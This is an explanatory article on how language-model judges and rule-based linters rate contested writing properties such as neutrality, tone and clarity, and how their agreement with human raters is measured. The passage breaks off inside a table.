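# Using language models to judge tone, neutrality and clarity when there is no single right answer

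## What it means for a writing property to have no single right answer

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to rate, label or compare texts. The prompt includes a criterion, which is a written description of the property to look for, such as "uses a neutral tone". The model returns a score or a label, often with a short explanation. Before LLM judges existed, people called raters did this work. People switched largely because raters are slower and cost more.

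Checking a language model judge is easy when the question has a clear right answer, such as whether a text mentions a date. Neutrality, tone and clarity are harder to check because competent readers disagree about all three, and often still disagree after explaining their reasons.

Software acts on these judgments even though they have no single right answer. Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, has been developing an editing tool called Tone Check, in which a machine-learning model prompts new editors to revise promotional or biased wording before experienced volunteers undo their edits. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how safety judges used in moderation, such as Llama Guard, sort users' requests and chatbots' replies into categories such as violence and hate speech. Developers also use judges to grade other models' outputs and to supply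 the reward, the score that a model learns to raise during training. If a judge that supplies the reward applies an odd reading of "biased", the model being trained learns that reading too.

### One sentence, three ratings

Suppose a web page says, "The Eastfield clinic is a pioneering centre for knee surgery." Three people rate the sentence for neutrality from 1 (promotional) to 5 (neutral).

A newspaper editor gives the sentence a 2 because "pioneering" is praise in the writer's own voice. A nurse gives it a 5, explaining that the word is factual because the clinic performed the country's first operation of its kind. A teacher agrees with the editor that the word is praise, but gives the sentence a 4 because the teacher thinks one mild adjective in a plain sentence does little harm.

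An LLM judge will typically return one number for this sentence. If that number is 3, it matches nobody's rating, and it is not obvious what would make it correct or incorrect.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a task subjective when it has several plausible labels instead of one valid answer. The clinic sentence fits that definition, but so do many other cases, and they differ in what could count as evidence that a judge is good. It helps to distinguish four situations.

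### Four situations

The editor and the teacher agree that praise makes a text less neutral, but they disagree about how much one adjective should count. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes this sort of difficulty as vagueness: like "tall", the word "neutral" has one meaning but no exact boundary. Longer definitions help only partly, because even a detailed rubric (a written list of criteria for a judge to apply) leaves borderline cases that the judge has to put on one side or the other.

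The nurse's 5 has a different source, which is that the nurse and the editor understand "neutral" differently. The nurse thinks a neutral sentence claims no more than the facts support, while the editor thinks it withholds praise even where the subject has earned it. Both are ordinary meanings of the word, so the criterion has several reasonable readings. Political philosophy has a well-known version of this problem. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all hold together, and that neutrality of effect is impossible because institutions such as schools influence the social climate whatever they do. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) adds a practical obstacle. Even someone who has settled on one sense of the word may struggle to check it, because nobody can fully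 discern another person's intent and the consequences of an action are uncertain. Rawls had states in mind, but the same distinction applies to web pages, since readers may come away impressed by the clinic even if its writer meant no favour.

Rating indeterminacy means that one rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating because the criterion has several readings. An LLM judge tends to settle on one of these readings without any sign in its output that it made a choice, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse. They cite OpenAI's rubric for political bias, which relies on phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". Different political traditions would interpret those phrases differently, and the judge has to use some interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that people do the same thing all the time, but they worry that a model applies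 one reading to a vast number of texts, that users tend to take its output as final, and that there is usually no procedure for contesting it.

A community can also settle the standard by policy, as Wikipedia does with its "neutral point of view" rules. Suppose the hospital's style guide forbids praise without a named source. The clinic sentence breaks that rule, and a rater who passes it has misapplied the guide, even if the clinic deserves the praise. A judge's verdict on compliance can therefore be right or wrong. But the guide may define neutrality poorly, and any rule leaves hard cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a park ordinance that bans vehicles and leaves a court to decide whether the ban covers an ambulance.

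Finally, some properties can be measured partly by their effect on readers. The International Plain Language Federation's *What is plain language?* defines plain language by whether the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. To test its leaflet against that definition, the hospital can give it to twenty patients, ask them when to stop eating before surgery, and count the right answers. The federation says that asking readers is the only way to be sure a document works. But the result applies only to those patients and that question, and a patient can answer correctly and still find the leaflet hard to read.

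Neutrality is the clearest case of a criterion with several readings. Fisher and colleagues observe that a text may seem neutral from one cultural or ideological perspective and biased from another. What counts as neutral also depends on the setting. On Wikipedia, a policy governs neutrality, but two editors who accept the policy may still judge the same adjective differently. A researcher interested in effects can ask readers whose side they think the writer is on. Fisher and colleagues also adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, which is a reason to prefer a scale to a yes-or-no question.

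Tone is messier because people use the word for formality, warmth, respect and sometimes neutrality itself. Wikimedia's "Tone" model highlights puffery and promotional language, which are breaches of neutrality. Standards Australia's *AS ISO 24495.1:2024* (2024), an edition of the international plain-language standard, lists "Project a respectful tone" among its guidelines for making a text understandable. A prompt that mentions only "tone" can therefore be read in several ways. If a hospital narrows it to warmth towards patients, raters will still differ over how much warmth a letter about a missed appointment needs. The hospital may have a house style that decides this, and it can ask patients how the letter struck them.

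Comprehensibility depends most on readers, and a test with readers can show that a rater is wrong about it. A rater without test results has to imagine a reader, and a surgeon and a new patient will imagine different ones. The judge's input may also lack some of what matters. The International Plain Language Federation counts roughly 485 ideas in the international standard, only 7% of them about word choice and much of the rest about structure and design. A judge given only the text of a leaflet cannot assess its layout. A text can also follow every rule an organisation sets for clarity, such as a maximum sentence length, and still confuse its readers.

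### Why disagreement does not prove that there is no answer

In *Faultless Disagreement*, the philosopher Kölbel introduces the idea that one person can believe a claim and another its negation without either having made a mistake. He contrasts disagreement about whether sardines are tasty with disagreement about how many other people are in a room, where at least one person must be wrong. He adds that people can also make mistakes about matters of taste. For example, someone who ranks one film star's looks above another's may have forgotten what one of them looked like.

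There is even a short argument that no disagreement is ever faultless. The nurse believes the clinic sentence is neutral and the editor denies it, so one of them must believe something untrue, and that is a mistake. Kölbel resists the conclusion by defending a form of relativism. Other philosophers reply that the two never contradicted each other, because the editor meant "not neutral by my standard" and the nurse meant "neutral by mine". People who build LLM judges don't need to settle this debate, but the second reply suggests asking raters what they meant.

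Missing information may also explain a disagreement. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, reviews how philosophers explain moral disputes without giving up on right answers: lack of evidence, bias, self-interest, too little reflection, and disputes that are merely apparent because each side is judging under different conditions. The same explanations can apply to ratings of text. If the editor learns about the clinic's first operation and changes the 2 to a 4, a missing fact explained much of the gap. If the editor keeps the 2, the gap comes from the criterion or the weight each reader gives it.

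Raters also make mistakes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates real differences of interpretation from lapses of attention, and both from the distortion that arises when a form accepts only one answer but the rater thinks two are reasonable. Vague instructions cause disagreement too. Khurana and colleagues give the example of labelling "Berlin decided ...", where some raters will mark Berlin as a place and others as an organisation until someone adds a rule to the guidelines.

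*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) adopts a three-step scale of tasks, from observable to abstract, to help researchers tell whether disagreement is noise to resolve or information to keep. The scale is useful for planning, but a single task can contain items of both kinds. All three readers would presumably give "Eastfield is the finest clinic on earth" a 1, and a judge that gave it a 5 would be wrong by any of their readings of neutrality.

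### Gold labels, reliability and validity

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its ratings with gold labels. A gold label is the one rating that they treat as correct for an item, often the majority vote of several raters.

Suppose the tester counts 4 and 5 as "neutral" and anything lower as "not neutral". The clinic sentence then gets the gold label "neutral", by two votes to one. The data no longer include the editor's objection, or the fact that the teacher agreed with the editor about the word despite voting with the nurse. The tester will mark a judge wrong for answering "not neutral", even though a professional editor gave the same answer.

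Two further terms come from measurement theory, the branch of social science concerned with how to measure abstract things. Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. Validity is how closely its ratings track the property they are meant to measure. A thermometer stuck at 21 degrees is reliable but not valid, because it would show 21 even in a freezer. Someone who tested it only on mild days could miss the fault. An LLM judge that calls nearly every sentence neutral has the same defect, and it will look accurate if most of the test sentences are neutral.

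Chehbouni and colleagues describe random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Repeating the question exposes only random error. They argue that research on LLM judges has studied reliability heavily and validity much less, and that this neglect is worse when the property is contested.

They argue that correlation with human ratings, the usual test of a judge, is good evidence only if the human ratings measure the property in the first place, and often nobody has shown that they do. The paper's best illustration is fluency in SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The original raters were told to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, and they rated five summaries side by side on a five-point scale. Later papers on LLM judges kept the benchmark but changed the question. One paper used its own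 definition and a three-point scale. Another gave no definition and asked which of two summaries was more fluent. A third kept the original definition but labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a word for a speech disorder.

Researchers have proposed using LLMs to judge hate speech and political affiliation, whose definitions are more disputed than that of fluency. A judge has content validity if its ratings capture all the relevant aspects of a concept, which is hard to establish when people dispute what those aspects are. Chehbouni and colleagues add that LLM judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, so replacing human raters with them can erase informative disagreement.

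This is a position paper that relies on other researchers' experiments on models from 2025 or earlier. Some of the faults it lists may fade as models improve. For instance, it cites findings that models often replace the prompt's definition of a criterion with their own interpretation, which better instruction-following would help with. A stronger model does not help with content validity, because the difficulty lies in the concept. The argument is therefore strongest where a criterion can be interpreted in several ways. Where a policy sets the standard, or patients can try using the leaflet, a tester can check the judge against something besides raters' opinions.

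Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) stress in *LLJ Cards* that validity concerns how people interpret scores in a particular context, and is not a fixed property of the test. If a model's judgments match those of newspaper editors on news copy, that doesn't show its judgments are reliable on patient leaflets. Chehbouni and colleagues also advise researchers to define the concept before they choose the tool. For the clinic sentence, researchers would need to decide whether "neutral" means "free of praise" or "no stronger than the facts" before asking a person or a model to score it.

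## How a language model judges a text and how a rule-based checker does

If the hospital's web manager defines "neutral" as "free of praise in the writer's own voice", the manager can put that definition into a prompt and send each page to an LLM judge. The alternative is a rule-based checker, which programmers call a linter. It runs a list of separate checks on a text and reports each failure, usually with its location. Each reported problem is called a flag, even if nothing is actually wrong. Many working tools combine the two methods.

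### From prompt to score

A judge's prompt usually contains the text, the criterion, a scale and instructions for answering. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) prints a typical one for SummEval, the collection of news summaries. The prompt tells the model to act as a strict, expert judge and supplies the source article, the summary, a single criterion and a scale from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). The model must reason before scoring and must give 4 or less if it finds even a minor flaw.

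Under that last instruction, the teacher could still give the clinic sentence a 4 and the newspaper editor a 2, but nobody who sees "pioneering" as a flaw could give it a 5.

A language model produces text by computing a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. When it reaches the score, it may put 60% on "4", 30% on "3" and 10% on "2". Most software keeps only the one number that the model prints, which here will usually be 4. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, recommend a weighted average instead:

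score = sum of (each scale point × its probability) ÷ total probability on the scale

In this example the weighted score is 3.5. The 30% on "3" is the probability that the model outputs a 3, not the share of readers who would give the text a 3. Some models put nearly all the probability on one number, so averaging changes little, and companies that sell access to closed models reveal few of the probabilities or none. The method also works less well with prompts that ask for reasoning first, because a model that has written out a case for a 4 may put little probability on any other score.

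### Where the meaning gets fixed

To score a text for neutrality, the model has to apply some meaning of "neutral", and no separate step shows the user which one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse. They don't apply the term to words whose context makes one sense clearly correct. They accept that models often have to pick a reading to be useful, and object only when the choice does some harm.

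When a language model gives an answer without an explanation, it can hide that a case is borderline. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", which state law had prohibited. The Bible contains passages that arguably qualify. A yes or no doesn't show that the book is a hard case, and an explanation of why it is hard might have helped the librarian more. An unexplained answer can also make a value judgment look like a factual finding. A manager who asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant and gets only a name may not notice that the model chose how to weigh productivity against leadership.

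Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that tightening the wording until different models give the same verdict does not address the problem. If every model applied the same interpretation of "biased", users would see no disagreement, even though nobody had argued for that interpretation.

The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Its argument is much weaker once the prompt's writer has chosen a meaning and published it, as the hospital's web manager has. The argument applies best to a bare instruction, the easiest kind of prompt to write, such as "rate this text for neutrality".

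One remedy the paper describes is a content-moderation system that checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy. A hospital could go further and run one prompt that defines "neutral" as free of praise and another that defines it as no stronger than the facts. If the clinic sentence failed under the first definition and passed under the second, the manager would know that the result depended on the definition.

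### Scoring one text or choosing between two

A judge can score texts one at a time, or it can read two and say which is more neutral. Choosing has an obvious attraction, since nobody has to explain what a 4 looks like. Researchers then turn many such choices into a ranking, often with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

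Two texts of equal strength each win half the time. A text with a lead of 2 wins about 88% of the time.

Licht and colleagues compared scoring texts singly with choosing between pairs on properties close to tone: fear in people's comments on immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in US congressional hearings. Plain scores bunched on a few numbers. On a scale of 1 to 9, one Llama model gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Pairwise choices did better than plain scores, but weighted scores, with five worked examples in the prompt, did as well as pairwise choices or better. For the advertisements, the largest model's weighted scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking (1 would mean the same order), compared with 0.87 for its pairwise choices. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*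 (2026) reports a similar result. Comparison's advantage came from where the scores fell on the scale, and it vanished after recalibration. The judges that scored papers singly had put them in much the same order.

A language model is also easier to distract when it compares two texts than when it scores each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took chatbot answers that a judge had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference then flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared answers directly, and in about 9% when it scored them separately. In another test, both answers obeyed every formatting instruction, so a tie was correct. Separate scores tied at least 84% of the time, while direct comparison produced a tie in fewer than 8% of cases. The judges were open models from 2024, so the figures may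 not apply to current ones. When tone is the criterion, a flip may also be justified, because a more assertive answer may deserve a different verdict.

A language model's judgment can also depend on the order in which it sees two texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave conflicting judgments on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the two texts swapped places. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such figures mislead, because most flips happen on pairs that are nearly equal. They used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice after a swap on 96% of the pairs that teachers ranked furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest. Its overall ranking still had a correlation of 0.825 with the teachers' ranking. A small model, Gemma-3-4B, kept its choice on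 only 22% of all pairs, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.676 with the teachers'.

This is useful for sorting a thousand leaflets from clearest to most confusing, but less so for a writer choosing between two drafts of the same paragraph, because the drafts are so close in clarity.

Scoring two texts and comparing them directly can also produce contradictory results. *TrustJudge* (2025) formally defines this problem to include a judge that scores A above B but prefers B or calls a tie when asked to compare them directly.

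### How the grading scale changes the result

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement between the students' and the models' average ratings with an intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the two sets of averages are identical, not just ranked in the same order.

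| Scale | All items | News summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but only slightly better than 0–100, and the scale that was worst overall did best on chatbot answers. There were only 25 items of each type of text, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the students ranged from 0.596 for Mistral-7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

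Li and colleagues also measured how closely each model agreed with itself when only the scale changed, and this result may be more useful for tone and clarity. Average agreement was about 0.95 for toxic statements but 0.74 for chatbot answers. A model asked for a mark out of 5 and then out of 100 doesn't simply convert one into the other, and its marks agree less where the criterion is looser.

Finer rating scales can also make a model's judgments worse. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models rated the political leaning of sentences, and the researchers converted the ratings into three categories. On a score that counts each category equally, agreement with the labels fell from 0.58 with a 3-point scale to 0.48 with a 21-point one. Prompts with a detailed rubric did worse than plain prompts for every model and scale. But the labels describe the news outlet, not the sentence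 itself. A model that correctly rated a sentence from a partisan outlet as even-handed would be marked wrong, so these results are weak evidence about whether rubrics help.

A number's familiarity can strongly affect how often a language model gives it as a score. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that when GPT-5-mini had to score texts on an artificial scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it answered 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. A 7.0 on that scale is equivalent to 80 out of 100. The most likely explanation is that 7.0 is a round number, since nothing about the texts suggests a score of 80.

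### How a linter checks a text

*Linting Style and Substance in READMEs* (Mynampaty, Josephine and colleagues, 2026) presents LintMe, a linter for READMEs, the introductory pages of software projects. One of its rules limits emoji. The program first parses the page into a tree of headings, paragraphs, links and other elements. It then extracts the emoji, counts them, and checks that there are fewer than 20 on the page, fewer than 4 in each paragraph and fewer than 2 on each line. If a count is too high, the program underlines the place and explains the failure.

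Somebody used judgment in deciding that 20 emoji were too many, but running this rule takes none. Anyone who disagrees with that number can find it and change it.

The same steps can look for loaded words. Suppose the hospital bans "pioneering", "finest", "renowned" and "world-class", and runs the rule on this passage:

> The Eastfield clinic is a pioneering centre for knee surgery. One patient called it "the finest clinic in the country". Its surgeons put other hospitals to shame.

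The checker flags "pioneering", as intended. It also flags "finest", although the writer attributes that opinion to a patient. The third sentence is the most boastful, but it passes because none of its words is on the list. The manager could set the checker to skip quoted text, but then a page made up entirely of quoted compliments from patients would pass too.

Clarity has a well-known formula. Rudolf Flesch, who campaigned for plain English, published his reading-ease score in 1948:

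reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text, and 60 to 70 conventionally counts as plain English. Here is a note to a patient:

> The list starts at ten. Stay nil from six. If your bloods are off, we may bump you.

It has 18 words, 3 sentences and 18 syllables. The score is 206.835 − 1.015 × 6 − 84.6 × 1, or about 116, which is close to the highest the formula can give. Yet a patient would need to know that "the list" is the surgeon's schedule, that "nil" is short for "nil by mouth", that "bloods" are test results and that "bump" means postpone. A clearer version reads:

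> Your operation is in the morning session, which begins at ten o'clock. Do not eat or drink anything after six o'clock. If your blood test results are abnormal, we may postpone your operation.

This explanation has 33 words, 3 sentences and 51 syllables, and it scores about 65. A rule requiring at least 70 would accept the hospital slang and reject the explanation. The formula has some use because long sentences full of long words are often hard to read, but it measures length, and short words can be obscure. It also gives one score for the whole passage, which doesn't show which sentence needs work.

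Both checkers are perfectly reliable, so all their mistakes are failures of validity.

### From an open prompt to pure code

Most tools fall between a free-form question to a model and a word list. An open prompt, such as "Is this page neutral?", leaves the model to decide what "neutral" means. A rubric narrows this by listing what to look for, such as praise without a named source or claims to be the best, but the model still weighs everything in one answer. A stricter design uses a separate model call to pass or fail each rule. Some tools of this type, such as GPTLint, also show the model examples of good and bad text. Mynampaty and colleagues call them "vibe linters". Tools at the far end, such as the emoji counter, use only code.

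The more a checker relies on code rather than a language model, the more of the decisions are made by the people who write its rules, and others can read and dispute those rules. Such a checker also misses more problems, because no list of words would catch a phrase like "put other hospitals to shame".

LintMe lets a user mix these designs within a single rule. Each rule is a short chain of building blocks called operators, of which LintMe supplies 21. The "extract", "count" and "threshold" operators are ordinary code. Another runs any JavaScript the user supplies, which could include an existing library for the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which is related to Flesch's reading-ease score. Another sends the text and a written rule to a language model, which returns a pass or a fail with comments.

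LintMe's neutral-tone rule depends on that last operator. It appears in the same menu as the emoji limit and can produce the same wavy underline, but an LLM judges the tone, with all the difficulties described above. Mynampaty and colleagues acknowledge that such rules will sometimes be wrong, and ask who decides whether a tone is neutral enough. The linter does help in some ways, because the rule has a name and a written definition, and a user who dislikes the definition can edit it or exempt a particular line.

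LintMe's underline may not show exactly where a problem is, because a complaint about tone, unlike an emoji, may have no exact position in the file. If a rule reports no exact position, LintMe marks the first line that contains the offending text, or line 1 if it can't find that text.

It can be hard to tell where a hybrid rule has gone wrong. In the developers' study of eleven users, one participant noticed that the hate-speech rule flagged "master" and "slave" separately but missed "master-slave". The participant suspected the hyphen and changed the counting and threshold steps. That didn't help, but rewording the instruction to the language model did.

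### RoastMyPost, a set of narrow checks in use

In December 2025, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small research organisation, introduced a public tool of this mixed kind in *Announcing RoastMyPost*. The tool comments on blog posts and research documents. Its checks, most of them narrow, cover nearly the whole range from code to open prompt. The link check is plain code that tests whether each web address exists. The arithmetic check tries a calculator program first and uses a language model only if that fails. The spelling check uses a script to choose between British and American spelling before a model checks the text. A fallacy check works from a list of error types, and one general reviewer is a simple prompt for the whole post.

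QURI warned at launch that the rate of false alarms was significant, and advised people to treat flags as suggestions for a human to review. Early users agreed. One praised the tool's spelling corrections but found that many other flags rested on simplistic misreadings. Another reported that the tool had labeled a post's main thesis false, citing the arguments the post was rebutting. The fact check also treated a fictional company in a quoted scenario as one the writer believed was real. These last two mistakes resemble the word list's trouble with the patient's compliment, since in each case the tool failed to account for whose claim it was.

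RoastMyPost's design contributed to some of its errors. It splits a post into chunks and checks each one separately. One user thought this was why the fallacy check kept objecting that claims in an introduction were unsupported when the support came later. A final step reads the whole post and removes weak comments, but it evidently let these objections through. The developer had also chosen to flag too many possible errors rather than too few.

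These comments come from people who chose to write in, and nobody counted what share of the flags were wrong. Nearly all the model calls used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The developer tried a stronger model on the fallacy check, and it seemed to give slightly better results at a much higher cost. A better model may stop mistaking fiction for fact, but it still can't consider a paragraph that isn't in its input.

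Style was a weak spot for RoastMyPost. One user wanted help finding wordy phrases. The developer had already tried adding a "Clarity Coach" and doubted that the tool could do much better at this than a writer with a good prompt.

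## Comparing a judge with human raters

Before relying on a judge, the hospital's web manager can ask staff to label 100 sentences from the website and see how often the judge gives the same label. Most people who test a judge do something like this. The result depends heavily on how the tester counts agreement and which answers the raters' form allows.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose staff call 80 of the sentences neutral and the judge calls 90 neutral, with this overlap:

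| | Judge: neutral | Judge: not neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: neutral | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Staff: not neutral | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the human raters agree on 82 of the 100 sentences (82%), 76 of them neutral and 6 non-neutral. A judge that labelled every sentence "neutral" would still reach 80% agreement.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, allows for this. It measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

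kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To find the chance level, imagine that the judge still says "neutral" 90% of the time but hands out its labels at random. It would match staff on 90% of their 80 neutral sentences, which is 72, and on 10% of their 20 non-neutral ones, which is 2. Chance agreement is therefore 74%, and

kappa = (0.82 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31

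Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, which is what the stuck judge would get. The manager's judge does better than that, but most of its 82% agreement arises because the judge and the staff both call most sentences neutral. The manager uses the judge to find promotional sentences, and it found only 6 of the 20 that staff thought were promotional.

Kappa depends on the mix of labels. If the staff and the judge had each labelled half the sentences neutral, the same 82% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.64. If people give every item the same label, kappa is 0 for any judge that disagrees with them even once, because observed agreement equals chance agreement. A test set with almost no promotional sentences can't show whether a judge recognises them.

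Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally bad. On the five-point scale for the clinic sentence, a judge's 3 against the editor's 2 would count the same as a 5 against a 1. Weighted forms of kappa give partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, does the same and can handle more than two raters.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models from nine providers to see how much the correction matters in practice. They made 118 runs in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments on three sets of test items. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers, for which experts chose the better answer or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct labels, many of them in mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one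 answer is marked as the better one.

Here are four of the judges, with raw agreement followed by kappa:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.511 | 96.4%, 0.841 | 95.6%, 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.489 | 95.6%, 0.875 | 94.3%, 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.465 | 66.4%, 0.283 | 89.2%, 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8%, 0.376 | 69.6%, 0.372 | 90.1%, 0.798 |

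On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 0.33 to 0.41 lower than its raw agreement (as a proportion). Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement and recommend that testers report kappa as the main figure.

The recommendation is sensible, but chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, since there are three possible labels. At that level, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78, a fall of 7 or 8 points. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figures leave out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so picking a winner in those pairs lowers a judge's kappa but not its raw score. On RewardBench, which has no ties, correcting for chance gives a result much closer to the reported kappa. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 94.3% of pairs, which gives a kappa of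 0.886 if chance agreement is one half, and the paper reports 0.879.

If ties explain the low scores on MT-Bench, the scores still reflect a weakness in the judges. Tripathi and colleagues also found that judges comparing two answers directly seldom called a tie. A manager comparing two equally neutral drafts would want to know that they are equal.

RewardBench is also a real example of kappa's extreme case. Its standard files put the better answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always "A" and every judge gets a kappa of 0. Norman and colleagues had predicted scores near 0 for this reason. After they shuffled the order of the answers, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

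The rankings changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges had kappas between 0.376 and 0.511, so small differences decided the order. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. A judge's score on a test with objectively correct answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will judge preferences, and presumably a worse one of how well it will judge tone.

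Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated the same questions, with a reliability of 0.992. It also preferred one position more strongly than any other judge in the study, so it was repeating the same bias. The researchers advise testers to swap the order of the texts as well as repeat the question, and to use at least two benchmarks of different kinds.

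The tested models had built-in reasoning switched off or cut to a minimum, and stronger models have come out since, so the individual scores will date quickly. The problem with raw percentages will remain, because it comes from the mix of labels in the test.

### How well people agree with one another

Norman and colleagues' checklist for testing a judge doesn't include measuring how well people agree with each other. Without that figure, the manager can't tell whether a kappa of 0.31 is bad. If two members of staff typically reach 0.35 on the same sentences, the judge agrees with staff almost as well as they agree with each other. If they reach 0.80, staff can recognize something in the sentences that the judge doesn't detect.

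For a fair comparison, the human raters and the judge need the same sentences and instructions, and the tester has to use the same measure for both. Comparing the judge's raw agreement with a kappa for the raters would be misleading, as would giving the judge a detailed rubric when the raters had only the word "neutral". Agreement among several language models can't replace the human figure, because models can share the same mistaken reading.

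Agreement among human raters gives a baseline for comparison, but it doesn't show that the raters are right. Hospital staff might agree closely because they all know their hospital's house style, while patients might read the same pages quite differently. Low agreement can come from vague instructions or haste as well as from real differences of opinion. A tester could therefore make almost any judge look "as good as people" by recruiting careless raters.

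### Can the judge replace one rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the human baseline into a formal test of whether the judge represents a group of raters at least as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three people who have rated the same items.

The tester sets one person aside, then compares both that person's rating and the judge's rating of each item with the other people's ratings. Whichever rating is closer to theirs wins the item, and both get credit if they are equally close. The tester repeats this for each person in turn.

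Suppose the judge gives the clinic sentence a 3. Using the average distance from the other two people's ratings:

| Person set aside | Person's average distance | Judge's average distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor (2) | 2.5 | 1.5 | Judge |
| Nurse (5) | 2.0 | 1.0 | Judge |
| Teacher (4) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Equal |

The judge's 3 does better than two of the three people and as well as the third. When people disagree about an item, a middle score is never very far from anyone's. A judge that always answered 3 still wouldn't pass, because it would do worse than the people on clear cases, such as "Eastfield is the finest clinic on earth", which all three would rate 1.

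The tester works out how often the judge did at least as well as the person over many items, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. The tester then subtracts an allowance from the person's score because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the judge would replace an expert and 0.1 when it would replace a crowd worker. Suppose the judge does at least as well as the editor on 70% of sentences, and the editor does at least as well as the judge on 80%. An allowance of 0.2 lowers the editor's score to 60%, so the judge wins against the editor if a significance test shows that its lead over 60% is unlikely to be luck. The judge passes overall if it wins against at least half of the raters.

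This is a better question than whether the judge's kappa exceeds a round number, and the allowance makes the trade-off between cost and quality explicit. But a judge can pass while doing slightly worse than the people it would replace. It can also pass by being close to the group on average, even if it never gives one rater's reasonable view. If the hospital replaces the editor with the judge, it may lose the only person who objects to "pioneering".

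### How a combined label can flatter a judge

Testers often compare individual human raters with each other, but compare the judge with the raters' majority vote. These comparisons aren't equivalent, because a majority vote is more predictable than any one rater's vote.

If each member of staff has an 80% chance of calling a certain kind of sentence neutral, two of them will give the same label 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority vote of three will be "neutral" about 90% of the time, and a fourth colleague will agree with it about 74% of the time. The fourth colleague would therefore appear to be 6 points better than the others without actually being better.

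A judge that always gives the most common answer does even better, agreeing with the majority about 90% of the time, compared with 68% for two people. It could do so without ever detecting the reading that a fifth of the staff hold.

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained language models to write more varied stories, using an LLM judge to label each story's genre, style and tone (humorous, somber or neutral). The labels formed part of the training reward, so the judge's mistakes could affect what the models learned to write. To check the judge, the researchers labelled 100 stories by hand. They report that people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time and that the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time.

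Those averages cover seven properties, and four of them are fairly straightforward, such as whether the story is complete:

| Property | Person with person | Judge with combined human label |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 100.0% | 94.1% |
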